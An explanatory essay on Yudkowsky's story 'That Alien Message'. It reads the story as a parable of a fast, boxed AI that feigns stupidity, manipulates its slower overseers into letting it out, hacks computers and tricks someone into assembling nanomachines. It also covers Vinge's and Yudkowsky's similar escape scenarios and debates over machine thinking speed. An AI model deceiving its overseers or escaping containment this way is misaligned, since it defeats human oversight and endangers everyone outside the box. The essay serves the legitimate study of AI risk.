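# "That Alien Message": how a story told from the fast side conveys the speed of machine thought

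## What happens in "That Alien Message", and who stands for whom?

*That Alien Message* is a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human rationality and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, posted online on 22 May 2008. In it, the people of Earth receive a slow and puzzling signal from the stars, work out that they live inside a computer simulation, and eventually get out of it. The humans stand for an AI in a laboratory, and the aliens who send the signal stand for the people who built it. A story about AI that puts humans in the AI's position and someone else in the humans' position is a perspective inversion.

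The story first appeared on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. In *overcoming bias*, a short account of that period, Yudkowsky recalls posting there daily from August 2007 to May 2009, with around 250,000 page views a month. The community blog LessWrong then split off from Overcoming Bias, and he moved his old posts to the new site.

In May 2008, Yudkowsky was near the end of a long series on quantum physics and had turned to how scientists arrive at true theories. The day before the story, he argued in *Einstein's Speed* that Albert Einstein had reached general relativity, his theory of gravity, with almost no experimental data, working instead from the general character of the physical laws already known. One known anomaly, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, could have guided Einstein, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, he used it only to check his answer. Yudkowsky then imagined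 an alternate Earth whose physicists stumble on the same equations after decades of patching Newton's theory. They insist that nobody could have found the equations from Mercury's orbit alone, "not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence". "That Alien Message" is in effect his answer to them.

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks, and a Bayesian one revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea in *My Childhood Role Model*, published the day after the story. He drew a line that had a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all towards its left end and continued to the right. He put the village idiot and Einstein close together because their brains have the same parts. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006, he told Yudkowsky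 that Einstein belonged far off on the right, where Yudkowsky would have put a computer the size of a planet.

The later book of his posts keeps the three pieces in the same order, in a part called *Science and Rationality*.

### The stars and the grids

The story opens on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 by present standards. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky guessed that about one person in a million has Einstein's raw ability, which would mean at least six thousand such people were alive in 2008. In the story the rate is one in a thousand, so a population of the same size would include about six million.

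One day some of the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are scattered around the galaxy, but Earth is the only place where their light arrives at these regular intervals. Most people think the sequence is a message in binary digits. More careful thinkers hesitate, since anyone who could do this to a galaxy and simply wanted to talk could have used a simpler signal, such as a big flashlight.

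People on Earth soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of 8. After 16,384 bits the pattern starts to roughly repeat, which suggests rows of 512 groups. The stars stop flickering after 256 such rows, about a month and a half in. Earth now has a grid of 512 by 256 groups, around half a megabyte of data.

After years of work, two theories remain. In the first, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the second, it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The scientists know they might be fooling themselves, so they occasionally show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data, and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students come up with the same two theories and nothing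 better.

Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that the objects in the "3+2-dimensional" space have moved a little and that none of the leading automaton theories fits. The third grid, ten years later, shows how the motion changes and forces a major revision of the equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the physicists expect. In about seventy years, humanity has worked out a good part of the physics of another universe from seven still pictures.

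Yudkowsky adds that on the story's Earth, the hardware melts whenever anyone tries to build a really powerful AI. He says he needs this only to keep flesh-and-blood people around for seventy years.

### "My moral?"

Yudkowsky breaks off the story here and states its moral in his own voice: even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. His topic is evidence efficiency, meaning how much a mind learns from a given amount of data.

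Yudkowsky grants that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, counted by probability. Ten perfectly informative bits could therefore pick one hypothesis out of 1,024 equally likely ones. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. But he disputes that the limit must be near what we are used to. To show how far away it is, he points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could calculate with, gives the simpler ones more weight, and updates all of them on each bit. This would take infinite computing power, and the story's civilization of physicists and cryptographers comes nowhere near it.

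Yudkowsky then claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. Readers have argued over this claim ever since. He supports it with the story he has just told. "We would think of it", he says, meaning human civilization with ten years to study each frame. He reasons that if people could manage that, a much better mind could too.

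### The long wait and the escape

The story resumes millennia later. By then, the sequence of pictures has turned out to show creatures with tentacles. They push objects around with some tentacles and hold other tentacles in particular shapes, trying to teach humanity to say "rock".

Humanity concludes that the aliens are not very bright, but are dangerous given what they can do to the stars. The physics of the 3+2-dimensional world seems to allow enormously powerful computers, and people become reasonably certain that their own universe is a simulation running on one. They decide against probing it for bugs, in case they accidentally shut themselves down. Everyone must pretend to be stupid while evolutionary psychologists work out how the aliens think and how to persuade them to "let us out of the box".

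The aliens take another million years to explain how to signal back. By then most humans are frozen, and a crew of nine cloned geniuses runs the planet. A hundred million more people are born into that crew, grow old and are frozen before the crew can slowly begin to carry out the plans.

Yudkowsky tells the escape in a few lines. The humans talk the aliens into giving them access to the alien internet, read what physics they can find there, and break into computers. They then trick an alien into starting a series of tiny self-assembling machines, which let them act directly in the outer world. By then, three days have passed for the aliens since they began speaking to the humans, and half a billion years have passed for the humans. Yudkowsky does not say what becomes of the aliens, only that they never suspected anything. The last sentence is about what they failed to grasp: "that we were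 smarter than them, and thought faster".

### The exchange of places

| In the story | In the case it stands for |
|---|---|
| Humanity | The AI |
| The tentacled aliens | The AI's human developers |
| The flickering stars | The AI's input channel, such as a webcam |
| One grid | One frame of video |
| The simulated universe | The box, meaning the computer that holds the AI |

An AI in this position is a boxed mind, meaning one that is confined to a computer and can affect the outside only through a channel its overseers control. The overseers, who run and watch it, are the aliens in the story and human developers in the case the story represents. For the first million years and more, Yudkowsky's humanity is boxed even more tightly, because it can receive messages but cannot reply.

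The match between the story's humans and a superintelligence is loose in one respect, because each human is at best a very clever person. Their achievements come from their numbers and the long time they have to think. Yudkowsky treats them as a minimum that a real superintelligence ought to beat.

The day after the story appeared, Yudkowsky explained in *My Childhood Role Model* why he had used people. If he had shown a Bayesian superintelligence in a box, looking at a webcam, he thought readers would have wondered how it could know what to make of a two-dimensional picture. They would have pictured a ghost in a box that knows only what somebody has told it, and would not have put themselves in the machine's place or tried their own ingenuity on the grid of bits. With a planet of physicists in the box, readers start solving the puzzle alongside them. His explanation is entirely about evidence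 and does not mention speed.

Readers can't see any of this at the start. The opening reads as a first-contact story, and one commenter took the first half for a synopsis of *His Master's Voice*, Stanisław Lem's novel about scientists trying to decode a message from the stars. The narrator is also outside the events at first. He speaks of "this world" and uses "us" only for himself and his readers, as when he says that a certain encoding isn't the one that seems obvious "to us". The interlude connects the two groups, because the "we" who would think of general relativity are people much like those in the story. After the interlude, the narrator counts himself among the people in the box and says the aliens are trying to teach "us" a word.

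The phrase "let us out of the box" was probably the plainest clue for regular readers, who knew of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a role-play in which he was a boxed AI trying to talk a human jailer into releasing him. The clue also helps explain earlier details. The careful thinkers were right that flickering stars are an absurd way to send a message, but the aliens need never have thought about stars. They were feeding pictures into a computer, and from inside it the pictures looked like flickering stars.

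In the interlude, Yudkowsky complains about people he meets who say that there is a theoretical limit to how much one can deduce from a finite amount of data. In the last paragraph, the aliens' "primitive equivalents of rationalists" go around saying the same thing, so a reader who agreed with the objection in the interlude finds that the losing side shares it.

Some of the first readers missed the role reversal until late in the story, or altogether. In the comments under *That Alien Message*, one newcomer to the blog asked whether the point was that the Earth people are collectively the AI. Someone replied that it was, and called the story a parable about AI safety research with the aliens "acting as us". Another reader, who knew Yudkowsky's earlier writing, spent half the story wondering what the point was and was then "completely caught off guard" by the ending. A third gave up about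 three quarters of the way through and went back to finish only after seeing that comment. Because these are only a few readers who chose to comment, we can't tell from them how many others were surprised.

### Where speed comes in

The first half of the story doesn't openly mention the difference in speed. The reader learns that ten years separate one grid from the next, but not how long that gap is for the senders. Those ten years are the humans' subjective time, meaning time as they experience it rather than time on the overseers' clock, and Yudkowsky dates everything up to the escape this way. Even the characters, watching the lesson about the rock, attribute the aliens' clumsiness to low intelligence.

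Yudkowsky doesn't reveal how much time passes for the aliens until the escape is under way, when he mentions that learning their psychology and winning internet access took "thirty of their minute-equivalents". A few lines later he equates three days for the aliens with half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of roughly sixty billion to one. A reader who returns to the beginning can then see that the decade between two grids was a tiny fraction of a second to the aliens, and that they had been showing the box a video.

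Yudkowsky did not present the story as one about speed. On 11 June 2008 he published *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, an index to the series that briefly summarizes each post. His entry for the story starts from Einstein's inefficiency, then describes a huge team of cryptographers and physicists who study an interstellar transmission bit by bit and deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. The entry doesn't mention the box, the escape or the aliens' slower clock.

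## How large is the speed gap, and how does the story make its length felt?

The ratio of roughly sixty billion to one does not appear in the story itself. Yudkowsky gives only the three days and the half-billion years, and leaves the division to the reader:

500,000,000 years × 365.25 days per year ÷ 3 days ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁰

About 61 billion seconds pass on the story's Earth, the fast side, for every second that passes for the aliens. This speed ratio is about 60,000 times the millionfold speedup common in arguments about thinking speed that don't use a story.

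The calculation uses one pair of round figures and assumes that an alien day is as long as ours. The ratio would be about 150 billion if the aliens' day lasted ten hours, and about 15 billion if it lasted a hundred. But Yudkowsky writes of the aliens' "minute-equivalents", which suggests that he has already converted their units into ours, so a 24-hour day is the natural reading.

At 61 billion to one, an alien second is about 1,930 human years. When the story appeared in May 2008, about one alien second had passed since Vesuvius buried Pompeii. An alien hour is almost seven million years.

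Yudkowsky dates nearly everything by only one of the two clocks. The ratio supplies the other.

| Event | Humans' time | Aliens' time | Clock Yudkowsky uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star changes | 1.005 seconds | 17 trillionths of a second | Humans' |
| One grid arrives | 49 days | 0.07 milliseconds | Humans' |
| Gap between grids | 10 years | 5 milliseconds | Humans' |
| Solving the aliens' version of protein folding | about a century | 0.05 seconds | Humans' |
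| Wait for a way to reply | 1 million years | just under 9 minutes | Humans' |
| Learning the aliens' psychology and winning internet access | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes | Aliens' |
| Working out the network protocols | 580,000 years | 5 minutes | Aliens' |
| Everything, from first contact to escape | 500 million years | 3 days | Both |

### The frame rate

Readers can check the ratio against figures that Yudkowsky gives in the first half of the story, long before he mentions the aliens' clock. At one bit a second, the 4,194,304 bits of a grid take about 49 days to arrive, which agrees with his "around one and a half months". A new grid comes every ten years, and an alien second lasts about 1,930 years, so the aliens are sending roughly 190 grids per alien second.

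That is a fast video feed. Cinema film runs at 24 frames a second and most video at 30 or 60. Conversely, if the aliens' camera took 60 frames a second, a gap of ten years between frames would imply a speed ratio of 19 billion, and half a billion years would last them nearly ten days. At 24 frames a second it would last them 24 days. The frame rate and the length of the escape therefore agree to within a factor of about eight, which is close for a story told in round numbers.

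The high frame rate makes one part of the plot harder to believe. The physicists in the story learn about acceleration from the third grid. Two pictures show how far an object has moved, but a third is needed to show whether its speed is changing. With five milliseconds between pictures, an object falling under Earth's gravity drops only about a quarter of a millimetre further in the second gap than in the first. If the 512 columns covered a scene a metre wide, each cell would be about two millimetres across, and the physicists would have to detect a shift of an eighth of a cell.

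They might manage it from the shading, and the aliens' world need not have gravity like ours. But an ordinary webcam would have made it much easier, because at 30 frames a second the same difference is about 11 millimetres, or more than five cells. On this point, the superintelligence that Yudkowsky imagines watching an apple fall has an easier job than the civilization he uses to argue for it.

### Where the half-billion years go

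People in the story spend very little of the time thinking. The first seven grids take the physicists about seventy years. Some millennia later, people understand that the aliens are teaching them a word. They then spend a generation on the aliens' physics papers and a century on protein folding. If "millennia" means five thousand years, all of this takes less than three seconds for the aliens.

Dealing with the aliens takes longer. The humans wait a million years to learn how to reply, then spend thirty alien minutes on psychology and persuasion and five more on the network. Those 35 minutes last about four million years for the humans, which is still less than 1% of the total. If the aliens communicate about as quickly as people talk, at 150 words a minute, each word would take almost 800 years to arrive.

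That leaves about 71 alien hours, or some 495 million years. Yudkowsky lists the steps that fill this time but not how long each one takes. The humans break into computers, which he calls trivial, and send instructions to laboratories. The laboratories make proteins, the post carries the vials, and an alien mixes them. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build successively better machines. Nearly all of the half-billion years must therefore go to laboratory work, delivery and assembly. If the vials spend ten hours in the overnight post, humanity waits about 70 million years for them.

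The half-billion years measure how slowly things happen in the aliens' world and are a poor measure of how much thought the escape required. If the humans lived ten times faster, the parcel would arrive at the same time by the aliens' clock, but the humans would wait 700 million years for it instead of 70 million.

The same slowness ought to affect the humans' use of the internet, but Yudkowsky is less careful here. He has them read "a tiny handful" of physics papers within about one generation. Even at the original one bit a second, they could receive more than a hundred megabytes in thirty years, which is plenty for a handful of papers. The delay is harder to explain. On our own internet, a signal takes around 70 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back, which is about 135 years at the story's ratio. If the aliens' network is like ours, a reader who requested a paper from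 a distant server would not live to receive the first bit. The papers must be on a machine close to the box, or the aliens' network must be much faster than ours.

### A hundred million births

Yudkowsky also conveys the length of the wait by having a hundred million people pass through the crew of nine. Nine people at a time over half a billion years makes 4.5 billion years of human life, or 45 years per person, which is plausible for someone who grows up, works and is frozen before old age.

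The sentence's position in the story creates a problem. It comes after the aliens have explained how to reply and just before the account of the thirty minutes of persuasion. According to the sentence, all these people come and go before the crew can begin to carry out its plans, and persuading the aliens was one of those plans. On the most direct reading, the births must fit before the persuasion begins, or at the latest within the 35 minutes it takes to win internet access and learn the protocols. Those 35 minutes are about four million years for the crew. If a hundred million people passed through nine places in that time, each would have about four months. With 45 years each, only some 800,000 people could pass through, and the crew would need about 1,100 members to reach a hundred million.

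Yudkowsky probably calculated the hundred million from the full half-billion years and put it a few lines too early. The sentence could still be right if the aliens explained how to reply and then left the laboratory for two days. If each crew member had thirty years, the hundred million would fit into that gap. But Yudkowsky mentions no gap, and the remaining steps would then have to fit into a single day.

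The crew also shows that speed and numbers are different things. Serial speed is how quickly a mind completes steps that must follow one another, not how many it can run in parallel. When humanity freezes itself and leaves only a crew awake, it keeps all its serial speed but gives up almost all its numbers. The crew lives 4.5 billion years in total, which a population of six billion lives through in nine months. The first seventy years, with everyone awake, contain over ninety times as many years of life. By the time the aliens explain how to reply, most of the thinking in the story is over and the crew is mainly waiting.

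### Readers' sums

Readers who estimated the speed gap themselves often got it wrong. In the comments under *That Alien Message*, an early sceptic wondered whether the lesson was that we could be in danger from an AI as smart as billions of very clever people and "a hundred trillion times faster" than us. That is about 1,600 times the story's figure. At that speed, the half-billion years would pass in less than three alien minutes, which is too little time for anyone to post a parcel.

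The sceptic then multiplied the speed by the billions of people to get the equivalent of 10²³ humans. With the correct ratio and six billion people awake, the figure is closer to 4 × 10²⁰. For most of the story only the crew is awake, and nine people at 61 billion times our speed equal about 550 billion of us. The sceptic's objection that Yudkowsky had assumed something absurdly powerful is almost as strong with the corrected figures.

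Another early comment, in the thread preserved from Overcoming Bias, was part of a discussion about whether the humans would want bodies in the outer world. The commenter allowed the aliens a little under a year to build them and concluded that humanity would have to wait another 150 billion years. A full alien year is about 61 billion human years. The commenter may have counted half a billion years for each alien day instead of for every three days, since 300 days at the mistaken rate come to exactly 150 billion years. The corrected wait is still more than four times the present age of the universe.

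Later commenters' figures also varied. One described the aliens as thinking "a billion times slower", which is about sixty times too low. Another correctly counted a hundred thousand frames in the million-year wait for a way to reply, but put the end of the persuasion at about three million years. The ratio gives four and a half million, including the first million.

These guesses range from a billion to a hundred trillion, and the plot reads much the same with any of them. Readers can't easily feel numbers this large, so Yudkowsky needs other ways to make the wait seem long.

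### How the wait is told

Scholars of narrative distinguish the time that passes in a story from the time it takes to tell the story. *Time*, an entry in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*, sets out four ways the French critic Gérard Genette described the two as being related. In a scene, they run at about the same pace. A summary covers a long period briefly, an ellipsis skips a period, and in a pause the telling continues while the story stands still.

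Yudkowsky uses something like all four. He begins close to a scene, describing the first 16 bits, then the first 32, then the first 96, which is a minute and a half of starlight. He spends more than 800 words on the 49 days of the first grid, followed by a two-word paragraph, "Years pass." The later grids get a few sentences each. The moral in the middle is a pause, and when the story resumes it has skipped millennia. From the moment the aliens explain how to reply, he covers the remaining half-billion years or so in about 330 words.

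Novels provide a baseline for how much time fiction normally covers in a passage. For *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood (2018) chose 16 passages of about 250 words from each of ninety novels, written over nearly three centuries. He and two colleagues estimated how much time passes in each passage, including time the novelist skips. A passage typically covered several days in the eighteenth century, but only about thirty minutes by the twentieth.

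By the same measure, the passage about the first grid covers about two weeks per 250 words, which is slow for a story about a civilization but brisk for a novel. The last part covers nearly 400 million years per 250 words, but on the aliens' clock that is only a little over two days, a pace that would not have been unusual in an eighteenth-century novel.

Other writers have covered longer periods. Marginal Revolution's *Time Passages* (2023), a blog post about Underwood's research, contrasts James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which is about a single day, with Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which covers two billion years in fewer words. But Stapledon had a whole novel and only had to make the time seem long, while Yudkowsky has to make a single period seem both very long and very short in a page and a half.

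Summarizing a million years so quickly risks making them feel short, because a reader can take in "a million years later" as easily as "the next morning". Underwood suggests that the opposite can happen in modern fiction, which can feel quicker than older fiction even though less time passes on each page, because readers are close enough to follow a character's heartbeat. The story's slow opening reduces the risk by showing the rival theories, failed computer runs and students brought in to check the results during the ten years between two pictures. Readers who stop to think about it can then picture the million years as a hundred thousand gaps of that kind.

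Yudkowsky then describes a hundred million people being born, growing old and going into the freezer, instead of just writing that another half-billion years went by. He also dates smaller jobs by generation, so that even reading a few papers happens in a particular "generation". A crew member with 45 years to live would see four or five frames of the aliens' video, too few to watch a tentacle finish a gesture. Nobody in the story lives through the whole half-billion years, and the plans survive only because each generation hands them to the next.

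*Time* includes a remark by the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin that helps explain why the ageing matters. He observed that the heroes of ancient Greek romances go through long adventures without ageing, so the time leaves no trace and remains "empty". The births and deaths in Yudkowsky's story are such a trace, but humanity as a whole hardly changes. On the real Earth, half a billion years was enough for the descendants of early sea creatures to become people, whereas at the end of the story the people in the box are still recognisably us, with the same plan and sense of humour. To that extent the time is still empty, though the cloning and freezing give Yudkowsky an excuse for the lack of change.

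The freezer also makes extra thinking time seem less like the advantage people usually imagine, because most of Yudkowsky's humans choose to be unconscious for it. "So humanity waits, and sleeps", he writes. When the crew can finally act, it follows "plans made eons ago" by people who have long since left the crew.

All this comes before readers learn how long the wait was for the aliens, though there are two small hints. The stars change every 1,005 milliseconds, an odd number that suggests the interval was not based on human seconds. Later, the evolutionary psychologists guess that creatures this dim might have needed "tens of their millennia" to develop science. The word "their" is easy to miss, but one alien millennium would be about 61 trillion human years.

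Yudkowsky tells the story in the present tense, in which humanity "waits" and "sleeps", until he switches to the aliens' clock. The next paragraph begins "From the aliens' perspective, it took us thirty of their minute-equivalents", and from there he tells the escape in the past tense. Readers have just followed a hundred million lives and now learn that the next stage took half an hour of the aliens' time. Because the slowness comes first, they have to fit it into the half hour afterwards. If Yudkowsky had given the aliens' time first, readers would have seen a quick escape and then been told that it felt slow from inside.

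After the switch, he moves between the clocks from one sentence to the next. He mostly counts in minutes and days when the humans need something from the aliens' world, and in generations and centuries when they only need to think. The last pair of figures comes in two verbless fragments, first the three days and then "Half a billion years, for us."

Yudkowsky mentions the aliens' "slower rate of time" only in his closing paragraph. Before that, the words for slowness describe the humans' experience. The crew "slowly" begins to carry out its plans, and the humans read the physics papers "bit by slow bit", although by the aliens' clock those bits could be arriving at 60 billion a second. The clearest case is the sentence about the tiny machines. The narrator, who has spent most of half a billion years waiting for the post, says that "we could finally begin to do things at a reasonable speed",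 just as events start to move too fast, for the aliens, for anyone to stop.

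## What do the arguments without a story say about thinking speed, and how do they stand now?

The usual argument that machines could think very fast starts from hardware. A neuron in the human brain can fire about 100 times a second. A transistor, the tiny switch from which engineers build computer chips, can switch on and off about a billion times a second. Dividing the transistor's rate by the neuron's gives ten million:

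10⁹ switches per second ÷ 10² firings per second = 10⁷

Any conclusion about thought requires two further assumptions. The first is that somebody can work out what steps a brain goes through when it thinks, or find other steps that do the same job. The second is that a single switch of a transistor can do the work of a single firing of a neuron. If both hold, a machine could go through a human train of thought ten million times as fast as a human, finishing a year's thinking in about three seconds.

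Thinking speed also depends on how fast signals travel, because the result of each step has to reach the place where the next one happens. *Plenty of room above us*, a page on the website Facing the Intelligence Explosion, says that nerve signals travel at 75 metres a second or slower and that a machine can send signals about four million times as fast. So signal travel time doesn't obviously undermine the speed comparison between brains and machines.

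The assumption of one switch per firing is very generous, and more recent versions of the argument relax it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allows 1,000 transistor operations in a row for each firing, which lowers the ratio to 10,000. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, they explain that they want to know how fast human-style thinking could go in principle, not to predict what it would take to simulate a neuron in chemical detail. They use today's transistors as a lower bound on what physics allows. The 1,000 operations cover only passing on a signal. Deciding whether to fire takes more, though they would be surprised if it had to take well over a thousand further operations in a row.

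### Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the idea of a fast mind to argue that nobody could safely lock up an AI. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman minds and examining what they produced. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with little access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given some years, could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take just over five minutes of the masters' time.

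Fifteen years before "That Alien Message", Vinge used two sentences to put the reader in the place of a boxed mind whose overseers think more slowly than it does.

He had a low opinion of this kind of mind, which he called "weak superhumanity", and guessed that it would burn out after a few weeks of outside time. At a million to one, three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the mind, so this is a minor criticism. He was more interested in "strong superhumanity", which would differ from us in more than speed, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind.

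Yudkowsky (2008) also used a factor of a million, in a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. At that speed, a mind would experience a year in about 31 seconds of our time. He described how such a mind might work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and have someone mix the proteins that arrive by courier. The mixture would build molecular machines, which would let the AI act in the physical world at something like its own speed. He imagined this taking about a week, or some 19,000 years for the AI.

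This is nearly the same escape route as in the story, including the parcel. The online draft of the chapter has a 2007 copyright date, so Yudkowsky had the plan before he gave it to the people in the box. In the chapter he apologises for the plan, because somebody with 19,000 years to think would probably come up with something better.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of mind a "speed superintelligence". It can do whatever a human mind can, but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a copy of a human brain running as software. In the passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

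These figures are fairly accurate. At 10,000 times human speed, four hours becomes four and a half years, about right for a thesis, and at a million times, eight hours becomes a little over 900 years. Bostrom is less careful with his best-known image, in which a friend's teacup takes "several hours" to fall to the carpet while the fast mind reads a couple of papers and has a nap. A cup dropped from a metre up lands in 0.45 seconds, which is 75 minutes at 10,000 times human speed. A three-hour fall would require a drop of nearly six metres.

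### Why a thousand people can't replace one fast mind

Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom are all writing about serial speed, and their arguments would be much weaker if large numbers of slow minds could do the same things. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, where each step takes a person one day and depends on the result of the one before. One person needs 1,000 days, and so do a thousand people, because only one of them can work at a time. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast needs one day.

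Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this property "serial causal depth". He thinks it explains most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. He also notes that the chip maker Intel could have afforded to hire many more researchers, but evidently didn't expect twice as many people to produce new chips twice as fast.

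Brains can take very few steps in a row each second. If a neuron fires at most 100 times a second, anything a person does in one second takes at most 100 sequential steps, which neuroscientists call the "hundred-step rule". Someone who recognises a face in half a second does it in fifty steps or fewer, with a huge number of neurons working in parallel at each step. A chip running at a billion ticks a second has 500 million ticks in that half second.

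To show how many steps a computer can run in sequence, Yudkowsky imagines people holding one unbroken conversation for the last 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, for a total of about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor in 2013 could run a hundred times that many steps in a day, though each would be something trivial like an addition. He says the comparison mainly makes him feel how badly we use our computers.

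Some evidence suggests that people working in parallel don't match one much better mind. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky uses the game as an example of how poorly people scale. He also notes that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence a good deal.

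It is easier to replace many people with one fast mind than the reverse. A mind a thousand times as fast as a person can do a thousand people's separate jobs one after another and finish when they would. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact. A person running at ten times the normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. The post concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. The main exception it considers is that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

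### What fast thinking can't hurry

Yudkowsky argues that faster thinking would speed up some sciences more than others, because researchers also have to wait for their equipment. Mathematicians are limited almost entirely by how fast they think, while astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for telescope time. His test for which limit applies is whether the laboratory closes at night. Nobody would shut down a particle accelerator so that the physicists could sleep, but most laboratories do close, so by this test the researchers' brains are slower than the equipment in most of them.

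A commenter under a later post about chip speeds gave the example of designing an engine. In one day, the AI does ten years of design work and produces a thousand candidates. A factory takes a month to make them all at once, and testing them under extreme loads takes another month. If a solid design needs ten such rounds, the project takes about twenty months. Human engineers would need a hundred years, so the gain is about sixtyfold (the commenter says fifty). Making the AI a million times faster again would save only the ten days of thinking.

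Other commenters replied that a mind with centuries to spare would look for a project with fewer slow steps, or write simulations good enough to replace most of the tests. People disagree about how far simulation can go, and the answer matters more to the practical conclusion than whether the speed ratio is a thousand or a million.

By 2013, Yudkowsky had become less impressed by hardware speed. As a teenager, he used to ask how fast chips would improve once computers were doing the research. In the 2013 paper, he doubts that faster hardware will be a key ongoing factor, because he expects better algorithms to matter more and because new chip factories take a long time to build. He still expects "some sort of incredibly fast thinking" to arrive eventually.

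In the same discussion, he says people should picture a fast AI as a whole human civilization in a locked box, not as the blind spirit they imagine. The civilization would get everything it could out of each bit of data and plan the quickest way to gain faster means of acting. He links to "That Alien Message" for an informal account. His 2008 summary of the story didn't mention speed, but five years later he cited the story in a section called "Returns on Speed".

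### The objection from clock speeds

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil objects to dividing the speed of chips by the speed of neurons and concluding that AIs think many orders of magnitude faster than humans. When a reader doubted that anyone argued this way, Erdil replied that Yudkowsky had done so in a debate with Robin Hanson.

Erdil's point is that a chip does almost nothing useful in one tick of its clock. On the A100, a chip widely used for AI, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 or more. Language models do most of their work by multiplying large grids of numbers, and the A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any such multiplication. One that keeps the chip properly busy takes about 100 microseconds. A large model might do 200 multiplications in a row to produce one token, the word or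 piece of a word that it adds to its text at each step:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, the chip produces 50 tokens a second for each text. It can work on many people's requests at the same time, but it can't start the next token of a text until it has finished the previous one.

The number of steps the model needs for each token offsets most of the factor of ten million. The A100's clock ticks about 28 million times while the model produces one token. A hundred tokens make roughly 75 English words, so a person talking at 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second, with time for about thirty neuron firings in a row during each. The chip ticks 14 million times as fast as a neuron fires, but the model needs nearly a million times as many steps per token, so it is about fifteen times as fast as someone talking.

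Erdil also argues that better output takes more time. A model can produce random words extremely quickly, but to get better ones, developers generally make the model larger, which slows down each token. OpenAI's GPT-4 was slower per token than its predecessor GPT-3.5, but Erdil thinks it is fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a hard task because it gets further. Chess is a similar case. Yudkowsky estimates that Kasparov looked at about two moves a second when he played IBM's computer Deep Blue. The usual figure for Deep Blue in their 1997 match is 200 million positions a second (Yudkowsky says two billion). That is about a hundred million times Kasparov's rate, but the two played roughly equally well, and Deep Blue won narrowly.

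Erdil therefore prefers to compare total computing work rather than speed. He estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly what one top AI chip could do in early 2024. He concludes that models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

### The replies

Several commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* accept Erdil's account of existing chips but dispute what follows from it. One proposes comparing speeds only on tasks that both people and machines can do, and on that basis puts the language models of early 2024 at ten to a hundred times human speed. Erdil answers that by this logic a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The commenter agrees that it does at arithmetic, but says the comparison that matters is on the hardest tasks that both people and machines can do. For the pace of history, the relevant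 task is research, which the AIs of the time could not do by themselves.

I think this is the right way to compare speeds, and it also shows why nobody could settle the question in 2024.

Another commenter argues from power density. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of working silicon, about 100,000 times as much as a brain, which gives off about a hundredth of a watt per cubic centimetre. Chip designers generally get more speed by using more power in the same space, so once somebody can run the brain's computations on silicon, there should be a lot of room to run them faster. The difficulty is getting many chips to work on a single train of thought, rather than supplying the total power. If one top chip matches one brain, as Erdil estimates, then 10,000 chips drawing 700 watts each could do 10,000 brains' worth of arithmetic on seven megawatts.

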